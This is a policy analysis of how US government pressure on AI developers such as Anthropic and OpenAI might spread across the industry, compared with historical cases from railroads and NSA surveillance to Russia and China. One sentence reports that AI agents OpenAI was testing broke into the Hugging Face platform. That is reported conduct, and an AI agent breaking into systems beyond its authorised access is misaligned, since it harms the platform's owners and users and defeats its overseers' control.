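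Ten days later, the export order against Anthropic made refusal look much riskier. Anthropic was already cooperating with government testers, so the order did not punish it for staying out. But the agencies still had seven weeks to design the voluntary process, and companies had now seen Commerce take a major model off the market in an evening. Kessler then told Congress, in effect, that companies had understood the risk. His testimony is the best evidence of pressure behind the review. It falls short of a threat against a named company, and it would be hard to challenge under *Vullo* because he was talking about the distribution of models, not anyone's opinions.

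### The White House accord

On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord describes four layers of control: safeguards that monitor models during training and use, an internal team to check that they work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

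The pact is not legally binding. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that reviews foreign investment points to the wording, which says the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the controls. The only firm promise is that they "will" meet regularly to set standards. By December the commitments had become more specific. According to Reuters, the White House announced on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

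The White House has named no penalty for missing these dates, but a company that missed one would still have to deal with the officials Trump put in charge of AI policy on October 4. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) lists four leaders of the new task force. Jay Clayton is the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating AI companies. Emil Michael wrote the Pentagon's risk memo against Anthropic. Scott Kupor runs the personnel office that blocked Claude in February. None of them has publicly threatened a company over the accord, and the task force did not exist when the companies signed. Their positions are therefore evidence that the government has leverage over the companies, but not that it has coerced them.

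The companies also had good reasons to sign. Many already had internal safety teams, and the accord leaves legislation for later, which may suit companies that want none. Amodei, who wants stricter rules, called it only "a start." But the promise to meet and set common standards exposes the signers to antitrust claims, and Crowell & Moring notes that private plaintiffs had already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. Ferguson's commission also enforces antitrust law, so he would have some discretion over whether to treat these meetings as a safety measure or as collusion.

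### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The commission can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. Its demands for information are compulsory, and if a company refuses, the commission can ask a court to enforce them. In October 2026, CBS News reported that it had confirmed subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission also wanted testimony from Anthropic's executives. The companies do not have to change their models to answer, but Anthropic has warned that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

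Such changes could come through a settlement. Companies often end an investigation by accepting conditions on how they operate, and these can go beyond the original violation. The insurers in New York, for example, gave up lawful NRA business. An AI company might agree to alter its developer policy, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the law required a change or officials simply wanted it. The accord may give the commission another option, since a company that publicly promises outside audits and then skips them could face a claim that it deceived its customers.

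Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ferguson has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for regulations that create a "moat" against competitors. This warning is the most suggestive evidence of a political motive, and officials have often made the same accusation against Anthropic. But worrying about competition is part of Ferguson's job, and he did not offer to drop the investigation if anyone stopped lobbying.

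The ordinary explanation is stronger here than for any of the other measures. In July a large number of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. An incident like that would give a consumer protection agency reason to ask whether the industry's safety claims were true, whoever was president. The investigation also covers several companies, including OpenAI, which has cooperated with the administration far more readily than Anthropic. Evidence of an offer like the one Vullo allegedly made to Lloyd's, to overlook one problem in exchange for a concession on another, would change this assessment. No such offer has come to light in the commission's investigation.

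## How one company's concession affects the others

A court ruling in one company's dispute can settle what the government may do to the others. A company's concession can set a less formal, practical precedent. It may make the next demand easier to make, get people used to such demands, or leave fewer people who can resist them.

### How one decision leads to another

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), law professor Eugene Volokh separates these effects. He defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you may like materially raises the chance that other people will later make one you oppose. The two decisions need not be alike. Being able to draw a sensible line between them doesn't help much, because the people who decide next may not draw it there.

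The effects of court rulings on other companies are the easiest to trace. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" applies to any supplier that an agency wants to exclude under the same statute. Judge Lin's retaliation ruling does not bind other judges, but other companies can cite it. When a company settles instead, the court issues no ruling that could affect others.

A first decision can also lower the cost of the second. Volokh imagines a town deciding whether to put video cameras on its street lamps. Only 42 percent of voters would pay for cameras with face recognition, so that proposal fails, but 56 percent would pay for plain cameras. Once the town has bought them, adding face recognition costs almost nothing, and 60 percent support it. Nobody has changed their mind about privacy, but the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they liked least.

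Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a first decision gives the government. When an AI company accepts "all lawful uses", the Pentagon gains a supplier that can replace the next company to refuse, contract wording that both sides' lawyers have approved, and knowledge of which arguments worked. Punishing the next holdout then does the Pentagon less harm, because it can manage without that company's model.

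One company's concession may also change attitudes. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, explains that people often assume an existing rule is probably sound, and then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasoning. Refusing a term therefore looks stranger as more companies accept it. Hegseth made use of this tendency when he compared Anthropic with Pentagon vendors that had not complained.

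The last effect is on political power. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* gives the example of a law that lets noncitizens vote, which could lead to more laws in immigrants' favor because the electorate has changed. An AI company that drops its limits likewise has less reason to back a competitor's lawsuit or ask Congress for limits on everyone, and it may even gain the competitor's customers.

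Volokh wrote mainly about voters, legislators and judges, and says he did not look closely at executive decisions. His cost argument applies most easily to those decisions, since a single official also responds to costs. His voting examples assume that a new policy needs broad support, which slows it down. A cabinet secretary needs much less support to send a company a letter, though a successor can withdraw the letter just as quickly.

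An AI company might also refuse a modest government request for safety testing because it expects testing to lead to licensing, even if both sides would be better off with testing alone. Volokh calls this the slippery slope inefficiency. He thinks firm legal limits can reduce it, because people are more willing to accept a first step when they trust the courts to block the next one.

The economist Robert Higgs made a related claim in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). He argued that governments take on new powers in a war or depression and give up only some of them afterward, so each crisis leaves the state with more authority. The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject this as a general pattern in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). They argue that nobody has given a good reason why government powers should only expand, and that Americans have usually recovered their civil liberties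 after wars. The Defense Production Act partly supports both views, since Congress let most of its powers lapse in 1953 but Hegseth could still threaten to use one that survived.

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how pressure on one company could spread. Five AI firms each have a restriction that the government wants removed. The firms value their restrictions at $1.5, $2.5, $3.5, $4.5 and $5.5 billion, counting customers' trust, employees' loyalty and the founders' own principles. Punishment would cost any of them $10 billion. Each firm multiplies $10 billion by the chance that officials will punish it, which gives the expected cost, and keeps its restriction if the restriction is worth more than that.

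| Risk of punishment | Expected penalty | Firms that keep the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 billion | Five |
| 30% | $3 billion | Three |
| 50% | $5 billion | One |
| 60% | $6 billion | None |

Suppose five firms each face a 10 percent risk of punishment for refusing to change their policies, and a public threat raises it to 30 percent. Two firms give in. Each concession gives officials another supplier to fall back on. If that adds 10 points to the risk for the remaining firms, the risk reaches 50 percent and two more give in. That raises it to 70 percent and the last firm gives in too, so the government has changed all five firms' policies without punishing any of them.

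If each concession adds only 2 points, the risk stops rising at 34 percent. The expected penalty is then $3.4 billion, slightly less than the third firm's restriction is worth, so the remaining three firms keep refusing. The original threat is the same in both versions, so the outcome depends on how much each concession raises the risk for the firms that still refuse.

A court ruling can reverse the sequence. If it cuts the risk of punishment from 60 percent to 30 percent, three firms again have reason to keep their restrictions, and at 10 percent all five do. A ruling can also limit the penalty. If judges forbid the broadest measures and punishment costs $2 billion instead of $10 billion, the expected penalty at a 60 percent risk falls to $1.2 billion, and every firm can afford to refuse. Lin's ruling against the contractor ban limits the penalty in this way, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling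 counteracts it by making the narrower penalty easier to impose.

Real companies would not reverse course so easily, because a firm that has already signed a contract without the restriction has to persuade its customer to restore it. The example also assumes that the firms decide separately. If all five refused together, the government could not punish them without losing every supplier it had, but competitors who agree on a common refusal risk antitrust claims.

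### What the Pentagon's other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement within hours of Hegseth's February 27 post. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the Pentagon may use the company's system "for all lawful purposes", subject to existing law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. OpenAI says it rules out mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

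OpenAI relies on technical controls to enforce these limits. It supplies only models with safety training, and it runs them only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, where they might guide a weapon. It also operates the safety software and can update it. Anthropic's limits were purely contractual. OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's wording but kept some control over what the system does while the military uses it.

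OpenAI says it can update the software that checks how the Pentagon uses its models, which makes Michael's mistaken warning that Anthropic might interfere during an operation harder to understand. The Pentagon may have minded this less because OpenAI had accepted that the law, not the company, sets the limits.

OpenAI then obtained more protection. After critics complained that the agreement could permit mass surveillance, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced in early March that the company was adding language to the contract. According to Notebookcheck, the Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a separate agreement. So a company that accepted "all lawful uses" could still win limits within days on who used its models.

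The value of these limits is disputed. In an internal memo that leaked in March, Amodei called the OpenAI arrangement "safety theater." Amodei was a competitor who had just lost the work, but the concern is reasonable. A ban on surveillance that refers to existing law adds little if existing law permits the surveillance. OpenAI has published only parts of the contract, so outsiders cannot tell which wording would prevail in a dispute.

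Even less is known about Google and xAI, which have not published comparable contract language. Under Hegseth's January memo, any new Pentagon agreement with either company should contain the clause. Hegseth also told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon, but he was bargaining at the time and did not say which companies he meant or what they had signed.

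The timing fits poorly with the idea that one company's concession led to the next. Hegseth issued his memo seven weeks before he punished anyone, and a vendor that signed because of the memo was following a general rule. OpenAI agreed on the day of the punishment, but it was gaining classified work, and no public evidence shows that officials threatened it. Its agreement probably mattered more for the Pentagon's bargaining position, because officials could now cite a leading developer that had accepted the clause.

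It is less clear whether the clause has spread beyond the military. Hegseth's memo does not bind civilian agencies. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates many of their technology contracts, proposed a clause that would let those agencies use AI systems for any lawful government purpose. If that became standard, a company could no longer avoid the term by giving up military work.

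### Evidence of chilled speech

The government's treatment of Anthropic might also lead other companies to keep quiet. The August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites a brief in which 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures could "chill open deliberation" about AI's dangers. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment without findings or process. The government did not dispute that its actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking.

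This is good evidence of fear, but it includes no example of a person who stayed silent or a company that changed a policy. Such cases would be hard to find, since a company that has decided not to criticize the Pentagon is unlikely to announce it. The people who signed these briefs were also speaking out in public. However, a company can object without using its own name by acting through a trade association, and four associations filed a brief in the Washington case.

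That document, TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), describes terminated contracts, frozen partnerships and contractors who spent weeks working out what officials' social media posts required of them. It also predicts that technology companies will "rationally recalculate" whether selling to the government is worth the risk. If enough of them decide that it isn't, the Pentagon will have fewer suppliers and each remaining one will be harder to replace, which, in the worked example, lowers the risk of punishment.

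### The law firms

The clearest recent test comes from the legal industry. In March and April 2025, President Trump signed orders against law firms that had represented his opponents or employed lawyers who had investigated him. The orders suspended lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and told agencies to end contracts with the firms. According to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*, they also required government contractors to disclose whether they had hired the firms. Much of the pressure came through customers, as it did with the later ban on doing business with Anthropic.

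Perkins Coie sued on March 11, according to States United's *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice*. On March 20, Paul Weiss made the first deal, offering $40 million in free legal services, and Trump withdrew the order against it. *Paul Weiss Deal With Trump Haunts Industry One Year Later* (Strom, 2026) calls this deal a blueprint for the eight firms that settled afterward. Only three more firms sued after the deal: Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey.

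The pledges also grew. ABA Journal's *Trump announces deals with 5 more law firms* reports that the next three firms pledged $100 million each. Four of the last five pledged $125 million each, and the other pledged at least $100 million. The demands may have broadened too. The firms had agreed to support causes such as helping veterans and fighting antisemitism, but after the first four deals Trump said he would have them negotiate tariffs and help coal companies with leasing, according to ABA Journal's *After 4 BigLaw firms reach deals with Trump*.

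This closely resembles the sequence in the worked example, but the first deal may not have caused the rest. All of the firms faced the same president and had seen the same orders, so some would probably have settled even if Paul Weiss had not. The final group included Kirkland & Ellis and Latham & Watkins, the two largest American firms by revenue, which could afford to pay more. Four of the last five firms to settle had also received letters from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about their diversity programs, and Trump said the commission withdrew those letters as part of the deals.

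Whether a law firm sued or settled depended largely on whether Trump had already issued an order against it. All four firms that sued were under an order, while the eight that settled after Paul Weiss did so to avoid one. A firm that has already been penalized, as Anthropic had been when it sued, has less to lose by going to court, and it has a signed document to show a judge.

The firms that sued won at first. In *Perkins Coie LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2025), Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia wrote that no American president had ever issued such orders. By the time the same court decided *Susman Godfrey LLP v. Executive Office of the President* (2025), every court that had considered a challenge to one of the orders had found grave constitutional violations and permanently blocked it. Susman Godfrey also won its case.

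On March 2, 2026, the Justice Department moved to drop all four appeals, as CBS News' *Justice Department moves to drop defense of Trump's executive orders* reported. It changed its mind the next day, and the D.C. Circuit let it continue. At the May 14 hearing, government lawyer Abhishek Kambli argued that the president was entitled to rely on precedents about his authority over security clearances, according to the Associated Press' *Law firms urge appeals court to keep blocking Trump’s sanctions against them* (2026). Paul Clement, representing the firms, replied that lawyers cannot represent clients zealously while they fear reprisals. The court had apparently still not ruled by November 19, when Simson (2026), in *Law Firm Exec Order Case Could Go To High Court*, reported that Clement thought the administration might go to the Supreme Court.

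The orders still changed what large firms do. A lawyer at the National Immigrant Justice Center told a court that the firms the center usually worked with had stopped taking new cases "due to messaging from the White House." In *To Dodge A Fight With Trump, Law Firms Cut Deals*, Masnick (2026), a fierce critic of the settlements, cites the legal writer David Lat's reporting that the biggest firms are mostly absent from lawsuits against the administration. This is Volokh's effect on political power, since the firms that became more cautious are among those best able to challenge the government in court. AI developers do not have that role, so their concessions would weaken other people's ability to resist only indirectly, for example if a developer stopped funding lawsuits or criticizing policy.

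### When pressure makes the next demand harder

Volokh notes that a first decision can also make a second one less likely, and the law firms provide some evidence of this. As of March 2026, a year after the first deal, Trump had not targeted another firm since the judges ruled. Officials had stated their motives so openly in the orders that the judges could easily find retaliation. Strom reports that in the same month another judge quashed Justice Department subpoenas to the chair of the Federal Reserve, finding that they were a pretext for punishing him over interest rates. David McGowan, a law professor, told Strom that the law firm orders did not cause rulings like that one, but were a strong example of what the administration was willing to do.

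The victories may have helped the firms that settled, too. The National Memo's *'Lost Leverage'* relays a Wall Street Journal report that some had stopped honoring their pledges, possibly because the firms that sued kept winning. ABA Journal's *What pro bono is BigLaw providing under Trump deals* gives a mixed picture, with Kirkland & Ellis reportedly helping the Commerce Department with trade deals while lawyers at Milbank, which had also settled, were challenging Trump's tariffs.

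Giving in also hurt Paul Weiss. In the year after its deal, more than 260 lawyers left, 70 percent more than in the year before, and the firm hired about a quarter fewer. Some may have left for other reasons, and the firm's chairman resigned in February over his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein. But a group of litigators left to start their own firm, a departure widely seen as a response to the deal, and a former US attorney moved to Jenner & Block, which had fought rather than make a deal.

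AI developers depend on a small number of researchers who can easily find other work, so employee protest could be more effective there. Townhall reports that almost 500 OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal. OpenAI added its new contract language within days, but it had also faced broader public criticism, so it is unclear how much the letter contributed. In the worked example, employees' threats to leave would raise the value of keeping a restriction. If they raised it by $1 billion at each firm, four firms instead of three would hold out at a 30 percent risk.

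Officials can also learn from defeat, and may give fewer reasons for their actions next time. Commerce issued the June export order in a private letter, and a company would have found it much harder to prove retaliation from that letter than from Trump's posts in February. Nothing suggests, however, that Commerce chose a private letter because of the law firm cases.

Settling also did not end the law firms' dealings with the government. On July 1, 2026, the Justice Department subpoenaed 14 firms for records of their communications about the deals, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *DOJ Subpoenas 14 Law Firms Over Trump Executive Orders and Deals*. The subpoenas arose from a lawsuit by the American Bar Association and went both to firms that had fought and to firms that had settled, so they were not obviously a new punishment. But the firms that sued have court orders protecting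 them, at least until the appeal is decided, and the firms that settled do not. If those firms resisted, they might face the executive order they had settled to avoid, according to people familiar with the matter cited in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Trump Administration Subpoenas Law Firms, Escalating Pressure Campaign* (2026).

The same lawsuit may eventually show how much the first deal influenced the rest. Knezevich reported on November 17 that a federal judge had told the White House to hand over its records of the orders and the agreements (*White House Ordered To Provide Docs On BigLaw Deals*, 2026).

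## What followed when states pressed private industry

The law firms' and Anthropic's cases are still in court. Many older disputes between governments and private companies have ended, and their outcomes show whether officials gave up the control they gained, kept it or extended it to other companies. The US government held the steel mills it seized in 1952 for less than two months, but it kept control of the railroads it took over during the First World War for more than two years.

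### Railroads and telephones, 1917 to 1920

In August 1916 Congress authorized the president to take over transport systems in wartime. By late 1917, traffic to the Atlantic ports had nearly overwhelmed the railroads, and President Woodrow Wilson used the power on December 26. Most of the companies welcomed the takeover. They had long wanted a single body to limit competition (Janson and Yoo, *The Wires Go to War*, 2013). The government also promised each company its average net operating income from the three years before July 1917 (Financial History, 2024).

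Wilson put his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge of the railroads. McAdoo raised rates by 28 percent and increased wages, and the railroads ran at a large deficit.

The railroad takeover soon helped to justify another. Supporters of public ownership argued that it was inconsistent for the government to run the railroads but leave the telephones in private hands. In July 1918, with telegraph operators threatening to strike, Wilson took control of every telegraph and telephone system in the country and put Postmaster General Albert Burleson in charge of them. The Navy had already taken over radio in April 1917, absorbing more than 50 commercial stations and closing the others.

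Some officials then tried to make government control permanent. Ten days after the armistice, a House committee chairman introduced a bill, with Wilson's support, to give the Navy permanent control of radio. In December another chairman proposed that the government negotiate to buy the telephone lines. Both proposals failed. Burleson had approved rate increases worth about $50 million, and state regulators won injunctions against some of them in ten states. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with the government in June 1919 and held that judges could not examine whether the president had good reasons or proper motives for the takeover. But by then the companies, the unions and many state regulators wanted the wires returned to private control, and Congress returned them that summer.

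The railroads' return is a weaker example of an end date than it first appears. In the Federal Control Act of March 1918, Congress called the law "emergency legislation" and limited federal control to 21 months after the exchange of ratifications of a peace treaty. The Senate never ratified the treaty, so the 21 months never began. Control ended because Wilson announced that he would return the railroads on March 1, 1920, and Congress passed a law two days before that date. Shippers, who had paid the higher rates, had lobbied hard for the change.

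The government also kept some of what it had gained. The National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads* (2021) notes that the 1920 law expanded the powers of the federal railroad regulator. The U.S. Congress' *Transportation Act of 1920* (1920) left intact the president's wartime power to seize railroads, and President Truman used it to take them over again in August 1950. Janson and Yoo conclude that Burleson's enthusiasm for mergers helped AT&T regain its telephone monopoly. Higgs's claim that governments give back only part of what they take in a crisis fits this episode fairly well, although the owners did regain what mattered most to them, control of their companies.

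### Phone and internet companies after 2001

In October 2001 President George W. Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect phone and internet data without warrants. The best account of how companies responded is a leaked 2009 draft report by the NSA's inspector general. Two companies had offered help before Bush signed the authorization. Within days of the signing, three companies that already worked with the agency agreed to take part. NSA staff told them participation was voluntary. Over the next five years, the agency sent companies 147 letters requesting help.

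The NSA approached four more companies, some of them internet providers, with much less success. One gave minimal help. Two declined, at least one of them because of concern about liability. The NSA abandoned talks with the fourth after the company wanted an outside lawyer's opinion.

Qwest, which served parts of 14 western states, became famous for refusing to give the NSA call records. Its chief executive, Joseph Nacchio, had learned that the agency had no warrant and concluded that handing over the records would violate telecommunications law, according to JURIST's *Qwest cites privacy law basis for refusing NSA access to phone data* (2006). Qwest's lawyers asked the NSA to seek approval from the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance, but the agency refused, according to the digital rights group EFF's summary of a USA Today report. Truthdig quotes the same newspaper's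 account that NSA representatives told Qwest it was the only large phone company holding out, which is much the same argument Hegseth used on Anthropic 24 years later.

Nacchio alleged that the government then denied Qwest contracts as punishment, as ABC News' *Ex-Qwest CEO* reported. He dated the NSA's proposal to February 27, 2001, more than six months before the September 11 attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pre-9/11 wiretap bid is alleged*. But Nacchio made these claims while fighting insider trading charges, and he said he had expected secret contracts to make up for Qwest's weak sales. The judge ruled the issue irrelevant, a jury convicted him in 2007, and no court ever tested the retaliation claim.

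The inspector general's draft describes a company whose chief executive agreed in February 2002 to supply call records for the Salt Lake City Olympics, but whose general counsel later decided against helping. The draft does not name the companies, but this one could be Qwest, which served Utah.

Even the companies that cooperated eventually wanted the government to compel them. In 2003 one company, fearing lawsuits, asked for and received a written directive from the attorney general. After the New York Times exposed part of the program in December 2005, a company asked for a court order before it would keep providing phone records, and the surveillance court issued one in May 2006. The order protected the company, but it also put the collection on a firmer legal footing and made it harder for the company to stop.

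Customers had sued the phone companies. On July 9, 2008, Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act, which shielded the companies from those suits. EFF, which was helping to lead the litigation, had lobbied against the act. A federal appeals court upheld the immunity in December 2011 (Justia, *Hepting, et al. v. AT&T Corp., et al*, 2011). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case the following October, which ended 33 suits, although customers could still sue the government (Insurance Journal, *Supreme Court Refuses Review of Telecom Immunity Surveillance Case*, 2012).

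Congress had shown that it might remove companies' liability after they helped officials, which weakened their main reason for refusing. The next company that officials asked for help would still risk its government contracts if it refused, as Qwest had, but could reasonably hope to pay no damages if it cooperated.

Yahoo had less choice, because a 2007 law let the government compel companies to hand over certain communications. Yahoo argued that the demands were unconstitutional and lost twice in secret courts. Techdirt's *Yahoo Threatened With A Secret $250,000 Per Day Fine* reports that a judge refused to suspend the order during the appeal, so Yahoo had to start handing over data before the appeal was decided. The government had also threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day, doubling every week, according to ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government*. At that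 rate, the fines would have totaled about $7.2 billion after twelve weeks, roughly Yahoo's 2008 revenue.

ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine* reports that officials, with the court's permission, then showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply. This is unusually direct evidence that officials used one company's defeat to press others. An NSA slide leaked in 2013 lists seven more services that joined the same program between January 2009 and October 2012. Some of them would probably have joined anyway, since the law applied to them too.

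Most of the records in Yahoo's case stayed secret for six years. Feeney (2014), in *Yahoo faced steep fines for ignoring government data demands*, reported the release of about 1,500 pages. Yahoo had fought to make the records public, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Yahoo says US government threatened $250,000-a-day fines to get user data*.

In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was still collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress banned this in 2015. But the 2008 law also included Section 702, under which agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant and pick up some Americans' messages too. That power expired on June 12, 2026, after the House rejected a short extension by 218 votes to 198. Collection continued because the surveillance court had approved another year of it in March, according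 to International Business Times UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*.

The companies worried about liability again when the law lapsed. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) had reported in April that some phone carriers might stop participating if the law expired. In November Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection. But he wanted the law renewed soon so that companies would not refuse to comply, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) described two senior Democrats pushing for renewal before newly elected members took their seats.

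### Two fights over encryption

The government had less success when it publicly asked technology companies to weaken their products. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones and other equipment. Federal agencies could obtain a copy of each chip's key and decode its messages. Using the chip was formally voluntary, but the administration promoted it through government purchasing and restricted exports of rival encryption products. AT&T agreed to build it into a secure telephone. Civil liberties groups and much of the industry objected that criminals or foreign spies could also exploit a back door. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the system, and by 1996 the plan was effectively dead, according to National Law Review's *From Clipper Chips to Claude* (2026).

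In February 2016, the FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to write software to get around the protections on an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the 2015 San Bernardino shooting. Apple refused, arguing that the government would use the precedent again. Federal prosecutors were already seeking Apple's help with other phones, and Manhattan's district attorney said his office had 175 it could not open. The FBI then bought a tool from another company and dropped the case in March. A magistrate judge in Brooklyn had rejected a similar request in a drug case, but no higher court decided whether the government could make Apple help unlock phones.

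These defeats slowed officials down, but the FBI got into the phone anyway, and officials still demand access to encrypted data. However, Apple kept its security design, and the government could not turn a single order into a standing arrangement as it had with the phone companies.

### Russia

Vladimir Gusinsky's company Media-Most owned NTV, a private Russian television channel that criticized the war in Chechnya and mocked Vladimir Putin. On May 11, 2000, four days after Putin's inauguration, armed tax police raided Media-Most's offices. Police arrested Gusinsky in June and held him for three days. In July he agreed to sell the company to Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, for $300 million and relief from Media-Most's debts. The press minister signed an annex to the agreement in which the government promised to drop the criminal charges against Gusinsky.

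Gusinsky left Russia and disowned the deal, but Media-Most owed Gazprom large sums, and Gazprom used the debts to take over NTV in April 2001. Many of NTV's journalists moved to another channel, TV-6, which went off the air in January 2002. The authorities shut down its replacement in June 2003. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had used Gusinsky's detention to pressure him into selling.

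Russia took over the oil company Yukos, though its motives in this case are harder to prove. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the company's chief executive and then Russia's richest man, had funded opposition parties and publicly challenged Putin over corruption. Police arrested him in October 2003, and the tax authorities claimed more than $20 billion from Yukos. In December 2004 the government auctioned the company's main production unit for about $9.35 billion to an unknown firm, which the state oil company Rosneft bought within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had denied Yukos a fair trial and enforced the tax bills disproportionately, but it did not find political motives proven. It ordered Russia to pay the shareholders about €1.9 billion, which Russia has not paid.

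Russia later used regulators instead of police against another oil producer. In December 2006, after months of threats over environmental violations, Shell and its Japanese partners sold Gazprom control of the Sakhalin-2 oil and gas project for $7.45 billion.

VKontakte, Russia's largest social network, lost its independence more gradually. In December 2011 the security service asked the network's founder, Pavel Durov, to close groups organizing protests over a disputed parliamentary election, and he refused. Two years later he refused to hand over the personal data of people who ran groups supporting the protests in Ukraine. Meanwhile, investors with ties to the Kremlin were buying shares, and Durov sold his 12 percent stake in January 2014. The company dismissed him in April and he left the country. In 2021 firms linked to Gazprom took control. The company, now called VK, later built Max,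 a messaging app that sellers have had to preinstall on new phones in Russia since September 2025.

Durov kept Telegram, the messaging service he had started abroad. Russia tried to block it in 2018 because it refused to hand over encryption keys, but gave up two years later. Durov's departure from Russia protected Telegram for a time but did nothing for the users of VKontakte, his earlier company.

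### China

Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma founded, planned to go public on November 5, 2020, in a share sale worth at least $34 billion. On October 24 Ma criticized financial regulators in a speech, and on November 3 officials suspended the sale. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba, the online shopping company Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. Ma gave up control of Ant in January 2023, and Ant paid a fine of 7.1 billion yuan that July.

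Officials also had ordinary regulatory reasons to act. Ant arranged about 1.7 trillion yuan of consumer loans and kept only around 2 percent of them on its own books, so banks carried most of the risk. Alibaba had stopped merchants from selling through competitors. But the timing makes it hard to believe that Ma's speech was irrelevant. The campaign soon reached other companies, including the ride-hailing company Didi, which paid a fine of about 8 billion yuan in 2022 over its handling of data.

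Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* describes how, as the fines tapered off, the government moved toward "golden shares", small stakes with special rights. The legal basis dated from 2017, when the internet regulator ordered all online news services to adopt a "special management" system, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares*. In 2021 a state-backed entity took 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats. An arm of the regulator later took 1 percent of an Alibaba media subsidiary. The Standard's *Chinese govt to take golden shares in tech giants Alibaba and Tencent* explains that these stakes can let the government nominate directors or influence important decisions.

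The Standard's *China takes stake in Tencent unit* reports that the government paid only 600,000 yuan, or about $82,000, for 1 percent of a Tencent subsidiary. The Alibaba stake was in a part of the business that brought in only about 4 percent of the company's revenue. This suggests that officials mainly wanted a say over media and content, and did not need to own much of a company to get it.

President Xi Jinping met Ma and other business leaders in February 2025, and a law promoting private companies took effect that May. The golden shares remained important, and Sayari (2026), a commercial data firm, was still analyzing them as a tool of state control in April 2026. It thought Xi had probably wanted a "symbiotic relationship" with the media and technology industries, not simply to limit private companies. The executives may prefer this arrangement to more fines, but an official with a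 board seat can object to a decision before the company makes it, without anyone outside knowing.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Demand | Leverage | Company's response | Further demands | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–1920 | Operation as one wartime system | Statute, with guaranteed income | Mostly welcomed it | Telegraphs and telephones followed | Returned after 26 months; seizure power survived |
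| Telephones, 1918–1919 | Operation by the Post Office | Wartime resolution of Congress | Complied, then lobbied for return | Officials sought to buy the lines | Returned after one year |
| Phone companies, from 2001 | Calls, emails and records without warrants | Appeals for help, then legal orders | Three agreed at once | Internet providers | Immunity in 2008; bulk phone records ended in 2015 |
| Qwest, from 2001 | Call records | Isolation; alleged loss of contracts | Refused | None known | Retaliation claim never tested |
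| Yahoo, 2007–2008 | Users' communications | Statute and escalating fines | Complied after losing in court | Officials showed the case to other firms | Successor power lapsed in 2026, but collection continues |
| Clipper chip, 1993–1996 | Government access to encrypted messages | Purchasing and export rules | AT&T agreed; much of the industry resisted | Similar demands later | Abandoned |
| Apple, 2016 | Software to unlock a phone | Court order | Refused | Other phones already waiting | FBI withdrew; law unsettled |
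| Media-Most, 2000–2001 | Sale of the company | Arrest and debts | Owner signed, then left | Two more channels closed | Lasting state control |
| Yukos, 2003–2007 | None stated openly | Prison and tax claims | Resisted | Pressure on foreign oil firms | Company dissolved; state firm got its main assets |
| VKontakte, 2011–2014 | Closing groups; users' data | Pressure from the security service; new shareholders | Founder refused, then sold | Attempt to block Telegram | Lasting control by Kremlin-linked owners |
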